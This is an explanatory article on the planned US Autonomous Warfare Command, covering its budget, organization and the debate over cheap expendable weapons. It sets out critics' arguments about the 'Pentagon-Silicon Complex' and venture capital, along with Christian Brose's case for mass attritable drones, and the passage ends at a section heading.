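# The "Pentagon-Silicon Complex" critique of the Autonomous Warfare Command and cheap expendable weapons

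## The Autonomous Warfare Command and its budget

The Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM) is a planned US military headquarters for drones, robots and other machines that fight without a crew on board. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026, and the Pentagon intends to have it running by October 1, 2027. Supporters want the armed forces to field cheap machines in very large numbers, as both armies in Ukraine do. Critics fear that the plan will tie the Pentagon to technology firms and their investors, an arrangement the journalist Sharon Weinberger calls the "Pentagon-Silicon Complex." They also fear that cheap, expendable weapons will make war easier to start.

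### A twelfth combatant command

The US military separates preparing forces from commanding them. The services, such as the Army and the Navy, recruit and train people and buy most of the weapons. Combatant commands direct those forces in operations. Federal law, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), defines a unified combatant command as one with "broad, continuing missions" and with forces from at least two military departments. There are eleven today. Some cover a region, such as Indo-Pacific Command, whose area runs from the waters off California to India's western border. Others perform one function worldwide. Transportation Command, for example, moves troops and cargo.

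AUTOWARCOM would be the twelfth combatant command, as Peniston noted in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (2026). It would be a functional command led by an officer of four-star rank, the highest now in use. Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities," as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Besides directing forces, the headquarters could then buy equipment and shape military careers, which is normally the services' job. Special Operations Command already works partly this way. Congress would have to approve the arrangement.

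Hegseth made the announcement in a "State of the Force" speech to junior officers and enlisted leaders at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia. He compared the military's existing high-end weapons to bolts of lightning and said the country also needs "steady wind and rain," meaning "mass drones and other autonomous attritable systems that flip the cost exchange" (quoted in Turse, *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, 2026). The cost-exchange ratio is what one side spends on an attack divided by what the other side spends or loses because of it. If a $1,000 drone destroys a $2 million armored vehicle, the ratio is 1 to 2,000 in the attacker's favor.

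Hegseth also stressed the speed of learning. "Ukraine's lesson is not that one type of drone wins wars," he told the audience, arguing that what matters is a system built to adapt. He therefore proposed linking weapons purchasing to use in the field, so that soldiers and engineers could quickly revise designs together. In the same speech he launched Project Meridian, a separate study of future warfare led by technology executives and a former politician.

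### Project Agincourt

A team under the name Project Agincourt has one year to prepare the command. Hegseth took the name from the battle of 1415 in which a smaller English army with longbows beat French knights in armor, a parallel, as he sees it, to cheap drones defeating expensive weapons. (France went on to win the war, as Vincent dryly observed in a later article.)

Two people run the project and report directly to Hegseth. Owen West, the chief executive, is a Marine Corps veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader. He took leave from his post as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for military use. Max Strasiser, the chief operating officer, is a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer who led the development of unmanned systems for a special operations unit. According to Hegseth, West handles "strategic risk, resources, and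 scale," while Strasiser concentrates on operational problems and the realities of combat.

After the speech, the Pentagon released the command's founding memo, *Project Agincourt: Pathway to the Autonomous Warfare Command*, which sets October 2027 as the date for its formal establishment. Hegseth promised that the command would have its own manpower, budget and purchasing authority, and dedicated careers for officers and enlisted personnel. A week later, the Pentagon had still revealed little beyond outline descriptions and short memos, according to Turse. In an open letter that followed in October, West and Strasiser proposed judging success by how fast an operational problem receives a working solution that can be produced at scale, rather than by paperwork milestones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

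A one-page memo of November 30 gave firmer details about the command. DefenseScoop obtained the memo, and Vincent (2026) described it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. West and Strasiser wrote that the command's mission now had official approval. The command is to lead the department "in autonomous warfare by integrating the Joint Force and industry," and to build and sustain cost-effective unmanned capabilities at scale "while winning the cost exchange." Its mission therefore includes the claim, disputed by critics, that cheap weapons pay for themselves.

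The memo also sets these deadlines:

- By December 4, 2026, Project Agincourt was to send implementation guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- By December 31, it is to confer with Congress on the purchasing and service-like authorities that the command would need.
- By January 7, 2027, the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander.
- By October 1, 2027, the command is to reach initial operational capability, the point at which a new organization can perform a basic version of its mission.

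Each service will set up a component, a subordinate headquarters that supplies its forces to the command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Army moved first. One day after the Quantico speech, its acting secretary, Adam Telle, signed a memo creating an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, which Demarest disclosed in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (2026). Telle also ordered the appointment of an executive to manage purchases of autonomous systems, told at least six Army branches, including aviation and armor, to design units around those systems, and opened two drone specialties to all units that could use them. Two weeks later the Army was converting its existing Futures and Concepts Command into the new command, now called the Futures and Autonomy Command (Myers,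 *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command*, 2026).

### From a small office to a four-star headquarters

In 2023 the Biden administration started Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) grew out of it in 2025. The Pentagon placed the group inside Special Operations Command, which has flexible purchasing rules and experience working across the services.

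Major General Steven Marks, the DAWG's director, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2026 that the group existed to match what commanders need with what engineers can develop and factories can make (*Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*, 2026). He called it a "proof of concept" for organizing missions that span the whole force. His main example was Rubicon, a specialized Russian drone organization that buys its own equipment, trains its own operators and develops its own tactics. According to open-source reports from Ukraine, it has hunted down artillery and supply hubs behind the front. Marks concluded that the advantage comes more from how an army organizes its drones than from having them. The same reasoning supports a separate command, though one Russian unit is weak evidence for reorganizing the entire US military.

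On April 29, 2026, Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would "shortly announce a sub-unified command of autonomous warfare." A sub-unified command is a permanent joint headquarters within a combatant command, from which it takes its authority. US Forces Korea, for example, is part of Indo-Pacific Command. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) named Special Operations Command as the most likely parent because the DAWG was already there. Another candidate was Southern Command, which is responsible for Latin America and had just formed its own autonomous warfare command, mainly for drone operations against drug trafficking.

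The Senate committee went further on June 11, when it approved, by 18 votes to 9, an annual defense policy bill that would let the Pentagon create a full Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command under a four-star officer. The provision permits the command but does not require it, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Congressional officials said Ukraine's example had influenced the idea, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The plan therefore had support in the Senate more than three months before Quantico.

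In July Hegseth began moving the department's scattered unmanned programs under a single portfolio manager, an official who oversees purchases of a whole class of equipment. That office now runs Project Agincourt, with West and Strasiser in charge, according to Newsroom America's *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026). It also builds on Drone Dominance, a bulk-buying program that, by the Pentagon's account, delivered thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for the 2026 war with Iran. Between April and September, the plan grew from a branch of another command into a headquarters with its own commander and claim on the budget.

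### Which machines count as autonomous

Many of the machines that officials call autonomous do not choose their own targets, although the command's name suggests robots that do. The Pentagon's governing policy, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." as quoted in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The definition depends on the operator's role, not on the machine's size, shape or price.

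Three examples show the range:

- **Remotely piloted.** A crew on the ground flies the MQ-9 Reaper over a satellite link, and a person decides on every missile launch.
- **Partly autonomous.** On some small attack drones in Ukraine, the pilot picks a target on a video screen and software steers the final stretch, even if jamming cuts the signal.
- **Fully autonomous.** Israel's Harpy circles over an area and dives on enemy radars that it detects. The operator chooses the area and the moment of launch but not the particular radar.

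Even these labels are rough, because a system can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. A drone may navigate by itself but still need a person's order to fire. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* therefore recommends stating which functions are autonomous, and within what limits, before calling the whole system autonomous.

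A weapon's cost is separate from its autonomy. An *attritable* weapon is one cheap enough that commanders can accept losing it in combat. The standard example is the first-person-view drone, a small quadcopter that often costs less than $1,000 and that a pilot wearing video goggles flies into its target. Because a person controls it all the way, it is attritable but not autonomous. An autonomous warship would be too expensive to be attritable.

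Such weapons allow a way of fighting called *affordable attrition*, in which a military uses many machines and accepts heavy losses because each one is quick and cheap to replace. Russia fights this way when it launches hundreds of Shahed-type attack drones at Ukraine in a single night, knowing that the defenders will stop most of them.

### The money

The DAWG had received roughly $226 million before the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it in the fiscal 2027 budget, some 240 times as much. All the drone and counter-drone lines in the request total nearly $74 billion, according to Inside Government Contracts. Pentagon officials have described this as the largest investment in such technologies in US history.

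The 240-fold jump is real on paper but overstates the change in practice. The DAWG was a small coordinating office, and the services were already paying for drones out of their own budgets, so $226 million was never the total of American spending on them. The new money would also last longer than a year. Of about $54 billion for autonomous systems, $39.2 billion is for a Drone Dominance request, described in budget documents as a "multi-year investment" in purchases, factories and advanced capabilities, DefenseScoop reported. Not all of the money would buy weapons that select their own targets, because the budget heading, "autonomous and remotely operated systems," also covers ordinary piloted drones.

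(The documents also list $54.6 billion in research and development funds for the DAWG. This must be largely the same money under another heading, since the two sums together would far exceed the $74 billion total.)

The DAWG request is 15 percent of the $350 billion package that the White House wanted Congress to pass separately from the ordinary defense budget. Some commentary has mistakenly called it 15 percent of the whole defense budget.

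| Denominator | Size | Share taken by $54.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Separate package | $350 billion | 15.6% |
| Senate committee's defense policy bill | $1.14 trillion | 4.8% |
| Both together | about $1.49 trillion | 3.7% |

Fifteen percent of the combined total would be more than $220 billion. Even the broader $74 billion for drones and defenses against them is about 5 percent of that total.

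Nearly all of the DAWG's new money depends on the separate package. The White House sought the $350 billion through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by simple majority, without the minority party being able to filibuster. Congress has funded drones this way before, and Marks told senators in March that the DAWG was already drawing on reconciliation funds. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that on October 14 Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems through reconciliation. AUTOWARCOM's start-up money was to come from the same doubtful bill, as Myers reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (2026).

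By November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, was saying that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen." He added that if any such bill was still possible, it would have to be smaller and aimed at the Pentagon's budget shortfall from Venezuela and Iran.

Senate appropriators, who write the annual spending bills, offered a partial substitute. Their $1.1 trillion Pentagon bill moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the ordinary budget, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). That is about a fifth of what the White House wanted, and drones would probably have to share it with munitions and the Golden Dome missile defense program, the bill's other priorities. Lawrence's *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (2026) described the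 bill as still a draft on November 19.

At the end of November, the command had neither the money nor the legal authority it needed. West and Strasiser were still planning their talks with Congress, and they wrote in their memo that without new legislation Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Mark Cancian, a defense budget specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had warned in October in *Reshaping Defense* (2026) that all of Hegseth's new initiatives face "a long process."

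Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had said in June that if reconciliation failed, the department would have to decide how many of its "exquisite" weapons, the Pentagon's term for the most advanced and expensive ones, it was willing to give up for low-cost autonomous ones, as Freedberg reported in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (2026). The department would then have to justify each purchase of low-cost weapons against the ship, aircraft or missile it displaced.

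## The case against: an alliance of the Pentagon and technology firms

If the Pentagon gives up ships and aircraft to pay for drones, much of the money will move to different companies. About a third of what it commits to contracts each year now goes to Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon), General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman, as the journalist Bernice Yeung reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. Such firms are usually called *primes* because they hold major weapons contracts directly with the Pentagon. Their newer rivals, the *neo-primes*, come from the technology industry. They include Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons; Palantir, which sells software for sorting military data; and SpaceX, which launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite network.

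Critics object to the alliance forming between these newcomers and the Pentagon. Most of them developed their arguments before Hegseth announced AUTOWARCOM, with the whole industry or the Biden-era Replicator program in mind, so anyone applying those arguments to the command has to extend them. (One commentary on the subject, which RealClearDefense reportedly ran in November 2026, does not turn up in searches, and nothing here rests on it.)

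### The Pentagon-Silicon Complex

The phrase "Pentagon-Silicon Complex" comes from *Valley of Death: How Big Tech Is Fueling the Future of War*, a 2026 book by Sharon Weinberger, a veteran defense journalist who now edits the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In Pentagon slang, the valley of death is the gap between a working prototype and a government contract large enough to sustain a company, where many startups run out of money. Weinberger is concerned about the power that the firms that survived this gap now have over their government customer.

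Weinberger's argument starts with who owns the weapons. The government often helped design the weapons it bought from older contractors, and then owned them. As Wright pointed out in *Beware the Rise of the ‘Pentagon-Silicon Complex’* (2026), the Air Force never needed Lockheed Martin's permission to bomb Afghanistan with the F-22. The newer firms keep control of what they make and can set conditions on its use. The idea that "a private company should dictate to the Pentagon how technology is used" has become reality, Weinberger told Wright. Her examples include the Pentagon's disputes with SpaceX and the AI company Anthropic, which she discussed on a podcast with Panter, *The Pentagon-Silicon Complex and the Rise of the Neo-Primes* (2026).

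This worry applies to some products more than others. SpaceX can cut off a satellite link because the link is a service it has to keep supplying. But once the Army has a crate of small attack drones, it can launch them without the maker's permission, unless their software depends on the maker's servers or on frequent updates. Hegseth's plan to keep revising designs in the field makes that dependence more likely.

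Weinberger is just as worried about the firms' leaders. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Alex Karp of Palantir and Palmer Luckey of Anduril present themselves as defenders of Western democracy. They have opinions on immigration, birth rates, how the country should fight and, in her words, "whom we should be waging war against." The heads of the older contractors presumably have political views too, but they cannot withhold an aircraft the Air Force already owns.

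Two of these executives, Musk and Luckey, now have an official part in planning. They lead Project Meridian, Hegseth's 120-day study, with former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's reporting. Luckey founded a company that sells the kind of weapons the command would buy. Turse wrote in The Intercept that Hegseth was inviting conflicts of interest, and former defense officials told the outlet that the study and the command were ripe for waste, fraud and abuse. These are forecasts by people who know the system, but the command has not yet bought anything that could confirm or refute them.

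Finally, Weinberger argues that a story about future war, still mostly untested in combat, has raised these companies' share prices. In a commercial that Palantir ran during the 2024 Army-Navy football game, a commander in smart glasses clicks "Confirm" and a fleet of drones attacks enemy ships. Weinberger notes that nobody has fielded such technology and that Palantir is not building it. Yet investors valued Palantir at about $455 billion in October 2026, though its revenue was far below Lockheed Martin's, which she attributes to the company's narrative. If she is right, Palantir's shareholders gain whenever people come to believe that autonomous war is near.

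Palantir's growth is a simpler explanation for why people buy its shares. Its defense revenue rose by an average of 50 percent a year over the past decade, according to a Brennan Center analysis that Yeung cites, and investors often pay a great deal for such growth. The commercial shows how Palantir advertises, but it is much weaker evidence of what motivates investors.

### Eisenhower's warning and what has changed

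Weinberger's phrase echoes President Dwight Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied forces in Europe during the Second World War. In his farewell address of January 1961, he told Americans to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex." The words "sought or unsought" mean that he was not alleging a plot. A large military and a large arms industry share many interests, and together they can bend policy even if nobody sets out to do so. His remedy was an "alert and knowledgeable citizenry," a line Herbst recalled in *The Charter* (2026) when applying the speech to today's defense firms.

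Much of the present criticism would have been familiar in 1961, when Eisenhower warned of the military-industrial complex. Wright concedes that war profiteering is as old as war, and the established prime contractors still spend far more on lobbying than the newcomers do. Before Weinberger applied Eisenhower's warning to Silicon Valley, Klare's *Welcome to the New Military-Industrial Complex* (2025) had described new firms with Silicon Valley's disruptive habits challenging the older ones for Pentagon awards.

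The Pentagon has less bargaining power with technology firms than it has had with traditional arms makers. It is normally the only American buyer of missiles and aircraft carriers, and it grew used to dictating terms. Lauren Dailey, who worked on purchasing in the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, said in a 2021 podcast that the department was "not even an important minority buyer" there, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported. Lockheed Martin has no civilian market for the F-22, but Google has more than a billion consumers and can turn the military down, as it did in 2018 when it declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. This applies much less to Anduril, whose main customers are governments.

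Weinberger thinks the technology industry left the military more over money than over ideology. Yeung largely agrees. After the dot-com crash of the early 2000s, she writes, founders were earning too much from consumers and other businesses to seek Pentagon work, although the Iraq war and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government spying deepened the distrust. Companies that came back for the money could leave again if civilian customers paid better, and a military that depended on them would be in trouble.

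The Pentagon also influences technology companies. Reason's *The Pentagon is eating Silicon Valley* (2026) complains that military spending has been drawing them away from consumers and back toward government contracts. Yeung found examples well outside the weapons business. Sion Power, a developer of electric vehicle batteries, announced a shift to military drones. Debut, a biotechnology firm that works on cosmetics, took $2 million to help the Pentagon develop a manufacturing facility. These firms were following government money rather than capturing the government.

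One recent deal is hard to fit into either account. On October 6, 2026, President Trump announced that Anduril would build submarines at Sparrows Point in Maryland and that taxpayers would receive a 40 percent stake in the new shipyard. Anduril says the stake is in a subsidiary set up to run the yard. Herbst found no published terms. The government may have gained some control over a supplier, or only a financial interest in its success, which would give officials a reason to keep buying from it.

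### The Quincy Institute on miracle weapons and venture capital

Weinberger asks who controls the weapons. *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare*, a 2024 brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, begins by questioning whether they will work as their makers promise. The brief criticizes Replicator, arguing first that American planners have repeatedly expected new technologies to transform war, only for the results to fall short.

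In Vietnam, the Pentagon built an "electronic battlefield" of surveillance and communications systems to find enemy fighters in the jungle. General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, thought it might be as revolutionary as the helicopter or the tank. The other side used fake bridges and other decoys, and the United States lost the war. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. Government auditors later found that each destroyed target had taken, on average, 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones. Drones and precision strikes failed to defeat the Taliban in 20 years of fighting in Afghanistan.

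These cases are good evidence that officials oversell new weapons, but weaker evidence that the weapons were useless, since the 1991 coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait within six weeks. Some of the cases even support the other side. The decoys in Vietnam and the roadside bombs that insurgents used in Iraq and Afghanistan were cheap devices that frustrated expensive technology, which is close to Hegseth's own case for drones. But the cases still show that an enemy will look for cheap ways to defeat American drones too.

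The brief's account of Ukraine has held up less well. The Quincy Institute argued in 2024 that Ukraine was relying on anti-tank missiles, rocket launchers, artillery and armored vehicles rather than on artificial intelligence, and that many of its drones adapted existing technology. By mid-2026 Yeung, a critic of the technology firms' lobbying, was writing that the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran had made the need for smaller, automated, networked weapons "eminently obvious."

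The Quincy Institute's second argument is that venture capital firms have a financial reason to press for more money for new weapons and for simpler buying rules. These firms buy shares in young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to grow enormously, and a defense startup can grow that much only if the Pentagon places large orders. The leading investors in defense include Founders Fund, started by Peter Thiel, who also co-founded Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz, which backs Anduril. The brief warns that pressure from investors could push AI-controlled weapons into use before anyone has properly tested them or assessed their risks.

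A contributor to Responsible Statecraft, the institute's online magazine, makes the stronger claim that the investors' business model determines which weapons are chosen. Investors put limited sums into things that move easily, such as engineers and technology, and cash out when the company goes public. Shipyards and aircraft factories suit them badly because they tie up large sums for decades. On this view, the new weapons are popular because they fit the investors' timetable, and no military strategy calls for them. The Quincy brief supports only the milder claim that investors push for these weapons.

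Its main case study is Rebellion Defense, a software startup backed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Rebellion raised $150 million in venture capital and was valued at $1 billion two years after its founding. It gave military officials tours, hired lobbyists and former Pentagon employees, and staked its future on a contract for a battlefield software tool. Despite these efforts, the Pentagon declined to fund the tool in 2023, and the chief executive resigned. The Quincy Institute calls this a cautionary tale but concedes that the losses fell on private investors. The brief responds that the government might feel obliged to rescue a similar firm once the military depended on its products. That fear is reasonable, but Rebellion's case doesn't support it, because taxpayers did not pay for the company's failure.

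The brief asks Congress for four main changes:

- Revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress nonpartisan advice on technology until 1995, so that lawmakers can check startups' promises.
- Make venture-backed defense companies disclose who finances them. In 2024, published estimates of venture funding for military technology ranged from about $6 billion to $33 billion a year.
- Stop these companies from taking money from sources that may act against American interests. The brief's example is Saudi money that might reach weapons startups through Andreessen Horowitz.
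- Restrict the "revolving door" through which officials and officers move to companies that sell to the government. Retired officers who join venture capital firms do not count as lobbyists, so the limits on lobbying their former offices do not apply to them.

Disclosure and revolving-door rules could expose conflicts of interest, but they would not show whether a drone works. The assessment office could examine the drone but could only give advice. Its revival also looks unlikely under the present leadership. The Quincy Institute partly blames Gingrich's Republican program of the 1990s for the office's closure, and Gingrich now helps lead Project Meridian.

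### The terms of purchase

Yeung's article looks closely at the contracts themselves, which the Quincy brief does not. Many defense startups want the Pentagon to buy through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the standard contracting rules, including the law that requires competition. NASA first used them in the 1950s to move quickly in the space race. They suit technology firms because everything is open to negotiation, including who owns the data and the intellectual property. The ownership problem that worries Weinberger therefore often depends on the terms of these agreements.

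In the Defense Innovation Unit's version, the Pentagon describes a problem, companies pitch solutions with short papers, slides and demonstrations, and the Pentagon picks one or more of them to build prototypes. In the defense policy act for 2016, Congress allowed successful prototypes to go into production without another round of bidding. This helps startups cross the "valley of death" between prototype and production, but it also means that the decisive competition may take place early, before anyone knows what the finished weapon costs or how well it performs.

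The Pentagon signed about 1,700 of these agreements in 2019 and 7,400, worth $18 billion, in 2024. Its inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the Pentagon did not know how many agreements it had, what they were worth or which had moved from prototype to production. Congressional auditors found problems with the data again in 2025. The Pentagon sends Congress an annual list, but the list is not public, so the alert citizens Eisenhower called for would have little information about the agreements.

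Poor records make abuse hard to detect, though they do not prove that any has occurred. Frank Kendall, who oversaw weapons buying under President Obama, encouraged the use of these agreements in some cases. But he told Yeung that they are also an ideal route to sweetheart deals and can leave the government with a badly written contract that it cannot enforce. Hegseth openly accepts part of this risk. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. In other words, he would rather waste some money than send soldiers into battle with outdated equipment.

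AUTOWARCOM would be well placed to buy in this way because its organizer, Owen West, came from the Defense Innovation Unit and Hegseth wants the command to have its own purchasing powers. The Intercept reported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, that the design of those powers would thwart effective oversight. Congress has not yet agreed to them and could still attach conditions.

### Where the critics disagree

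Some of these critics would object to the weapons whoever made them and however good the contracts were. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, opposes machines that "reduce living people to data points." A writer in The Nation (2024) warned that malfunctions could kill civilians and that automated systems could escalate a conflict between major powers. Responsible Statecraft's *What happens if the robot army is defeated?* argues on military grounds that the armed forces should pause before staking so much on uncrewed weapons that might lose.

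Kendall is at the other end of the spectrum. "When technology provides an advantage in warfare, it's adopted," he told Yeung, and he wants governments to work out how to keep such weapons within the laws of war. His objections are to loose contracts and weak accountability. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, compares the rush into defense technology to the California Gold Rush and points out that taxpayers are supplying much of the money. Elke Schwarz, who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, is harder to place. She argues that investors have reshaped military culture around speed and scale, so the way the Pentagon buys also affects how it thinks about fighting.

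The Quincy Institute belongs partly to both camps. It wants a wide public debate before machines take over more of the "kill chain," the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, but its detailed proposals are about disclosure, lobbying and expert advice. It also accepts that startups may be more nimble than the primes, whose mergers after the Cold War it blames for a costly and inflexible arms industry. Palantir's executives criticize those mergers in much the same way when they argue for letting new firms in.

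Critics disagree most deeply about companies that refuse to let the military use their technology in certain ways. In 2026 nearly 1,000 Google employees and about 100 from OpenAI signed an open letter urging their employers not to let the Pentagon use their AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Opponents of autonomous weapons can see such a refusal as a useful check on the Pentagon, but Weinberger sees a company's power to refuse as part of the problem, because the next executive may refuse for worse reasons or insist on a war that voters do not want. A critic who holds both views has to explain who should decide instead, and the obvious candidate is Congress.

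### What the critique needs to be true

Taken as a whole, the case against AUTOWARCOM rests on four claims:

1. Cheap, expendable weapons will not save money or win battles on the scale that their supporters promise.
2. Private investors influence what the Pentagon buys, so that some weapons win contracts because they suit investors and not because the military needs them.
3. Companies have gained a say over how the military uses their products, and neither the Pentagon nor Congress can reliably overrule them.
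4. Expendable machines make war easier to start, because leaders can order an attack without putting many of their own people at risk.

Few critics rely on all four claims. Kendall's objections to the contracts would stand even if every drone worked perfectly, and the campaigners against killer robots do not depend on any claim about investors. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (2026) makes the fourth claim most fully. It draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who linked war to the people as well as to the army and the government. Mass conscription tied a state's wars to the families who had to fight them. Machines weaken that tie and create what economists call a moral hazard, in which the people who take a risk do not suffer its consequences.

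The claims about performance and about starting wars could both be true, though they seem to conflict. A writer for Common Dreams presents them as alternatives, arguing that either the new systems will not work as advertised, or they will work and make war more likely and more deadly. But even systems that fail could make war more likely, because leaders are tempted into war by the belief that the machines will win it easily. Westmoreland held a belief of that kind about Vietnam.

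## The case for the command and for cheap autonomous weapons

Supporters of AUTOWARCOM start from the prospect of a war with China over Taiwan. The fullest version of their case is Christian Brose's *Moneyball Military* (2023), published three years before Hegseth's speech. Brose warned that the United States might lose such a war because it depends on a few large, expensive ships and aircraft that it could not replace during the fighting. The title refers to the Oakland A's, a baseball team that won on the lowest payroll in the major leagues, and Brose wanted the Pentagon to copy the team's thrift by buying many small, cheap, autonomous machines.

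Brose had a stake in the outcome, because he was chief strategy officer of Anduril when he wrote the essay, as its author's note discloses. He had earlier been staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee. He praised the Air Force's plan for 1,000 to 2,000 "collaborative combat aircraft," in effect cheap uncrewed fighter jets, and Anduril later built one of the prototypes. His job is a good reason to be wary of his confidence in firms like his own, but less reason to doubt his figures, most of which come from government reports and the press. People who weren't vendors also held such views. Frank Kendall, who announced those aircraft as Air Force secretary, is now a critic of loose contracts.

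### Too few ships, built too slowly

According to Brose, China has spent three decades preparing to defeat the way the United States fights. American forces rely on carriers, air bases and satellites to strike from far away. China has built sensors to find them and large stocks of missiles, antisatellite weapons and cyber tools to disable them. Missiles that cost millions of dollars can now threaten ships that cost billions.

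Losses would matter less if American industry could replace them, but Brose thinks it can't. He cites a Navy estimate that China has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. Most of that capacity builds merchant ships, so the figure exaggerates the gap in warships, though Brose answers that the same yards can build either. He expected the US fleet to stay below 300 ships through the 2020s while China's reached 440 by 2030. The United States is also short of munitions. Ukraine used up a decade's production of antitank and antiaircraft weapons in the first months of the war, and war games suggest that American forces would run out of their most important munitions within weeks of fighting China.

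Brose's remedy is affordable attrition. Thousands of cheap machines would give Chinese sensors far more targets to sort through, and each target would be less worth a missile to destroy. American commanders could lose many of them and keep fighting. The United States could also give them to Taiwan and other allies in large numbers, so that China would face well-armed neighbors as well as the US Navy. Brose hopes that Chinese planners would then put off an attack because they had prepared for a different war.

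Such weapons have to be easy to manufacture. In 2022 the Air Force asked for 525 long-range JASSM-ER cruise missiles, the most the factory could make in a year, at $1.35 million each. One Tesla plant was making 4,000 to 5,000 cars a week at about $37,000 each. Brose doubts that the missile is more complex than the car, let alone 36 times more costly to produce. The comparison is a little unfair, because a missile has to carry a warhead and survive enemy defenses. The car plant also makes 400 to 500 times as many units a year, which lowers the cost of each one, but volume is largely his point, since the Pentagon seldom buys enough of anything to bring the price down.

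China's ability to mass-produce drones as well as ships is a harder problem for Brose. At Quantico, Hegseth credited cheap computing, artificial intelligence and commercial manufacturing with the spread of "low-cost, high-precision strike," as quoted by Chastain (2026) in *Hegseth Announces New Autonomous Warfare Command to Transform Drone Warfare*. China has all three. The United States assembles only 300,000 to 400,000 drones a year, against some 3.5 million in Ukraine in 2025. Those figures come from an essay by retired general David Petraeus, who led US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Isaac Flanagan in ThreatBeat's *The Autonomous Battlefield and Why the U.S. Military Isn't Ready for It*. The United States would have to build this industry before it could gain the advantage Brose describes.

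Uncrewed machines are not always cheap. In the spring of 2026 Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, objected to what the Navy planned to spend on 70 uncrewed ships. Nextgov's *SOCOM adding AI, autonomy 'at every level,' commander says* (2026) observed that the ships were good value compared with a destroyer, but not compared with the robot boats Ukraine has used to hem in the Russian fleet. However, Ukraine's boats work close to home, and a vessel for the Pacific needs more fuel and a sturdier hull.

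Brose wanted results at scale within two years because American officials feared that China might invade Taiwan by 2027. AUTOWARCOM is due to begin work in October 2027, which is late by his timetable. Supporters reply that further delay would be worse. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare* says it would leave the country with "an expensive, manned fleet in an age of attritable, intelligent swarms."

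### Giving commanders money to spend

The argument for a separate headquarters begins with the split between the services, which buy weapons, and the combatant commands, which use them. Brose compares the commands to customers who have no money. The services plan many years ahead, and it can take close to a decade to get from a stated need to a contract. That pace may suit a warship that will serve for 30 years, but a drone could be out of date before it arrived, and the officer who asked for it would have moved to another job.

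Brose would therefore let the commands buy cheap, short-lived weapons for themselves. Hegseth's request for "service-like authorities" is close to that idea, and the official reason for AUTOWARCOM is that purchasing has not kept pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). But Brose thought the Pentagon had already created enough new organizations and should give them more money and authority, above all the Defense Innovation Unit, rather than add a headquarters. Hegseth instead created another organization and took the unit's director, Owen West, to set it up.

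A four-star general has more influence over the budget than an office director. An opinion piece in DefenseScoop complains that the Pentagon paid for new ideas "on the margins" while it protected its older programs. Rank helps to change that because, as CSIS's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Rethink the Unified Command Plan* points out, the more senior the officer in charge of a capability, the easier it is to argue for a share of the money. CSIS means this as a warning, though. In 2019, worry that space lacked advocates led Washington to create both a Space Force and a Space Command at almost the same time, which CSIS considers an overcorrection. A powerful advocate for drones would also keep asking for more after the military had enough.

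### The two reforms of 1986

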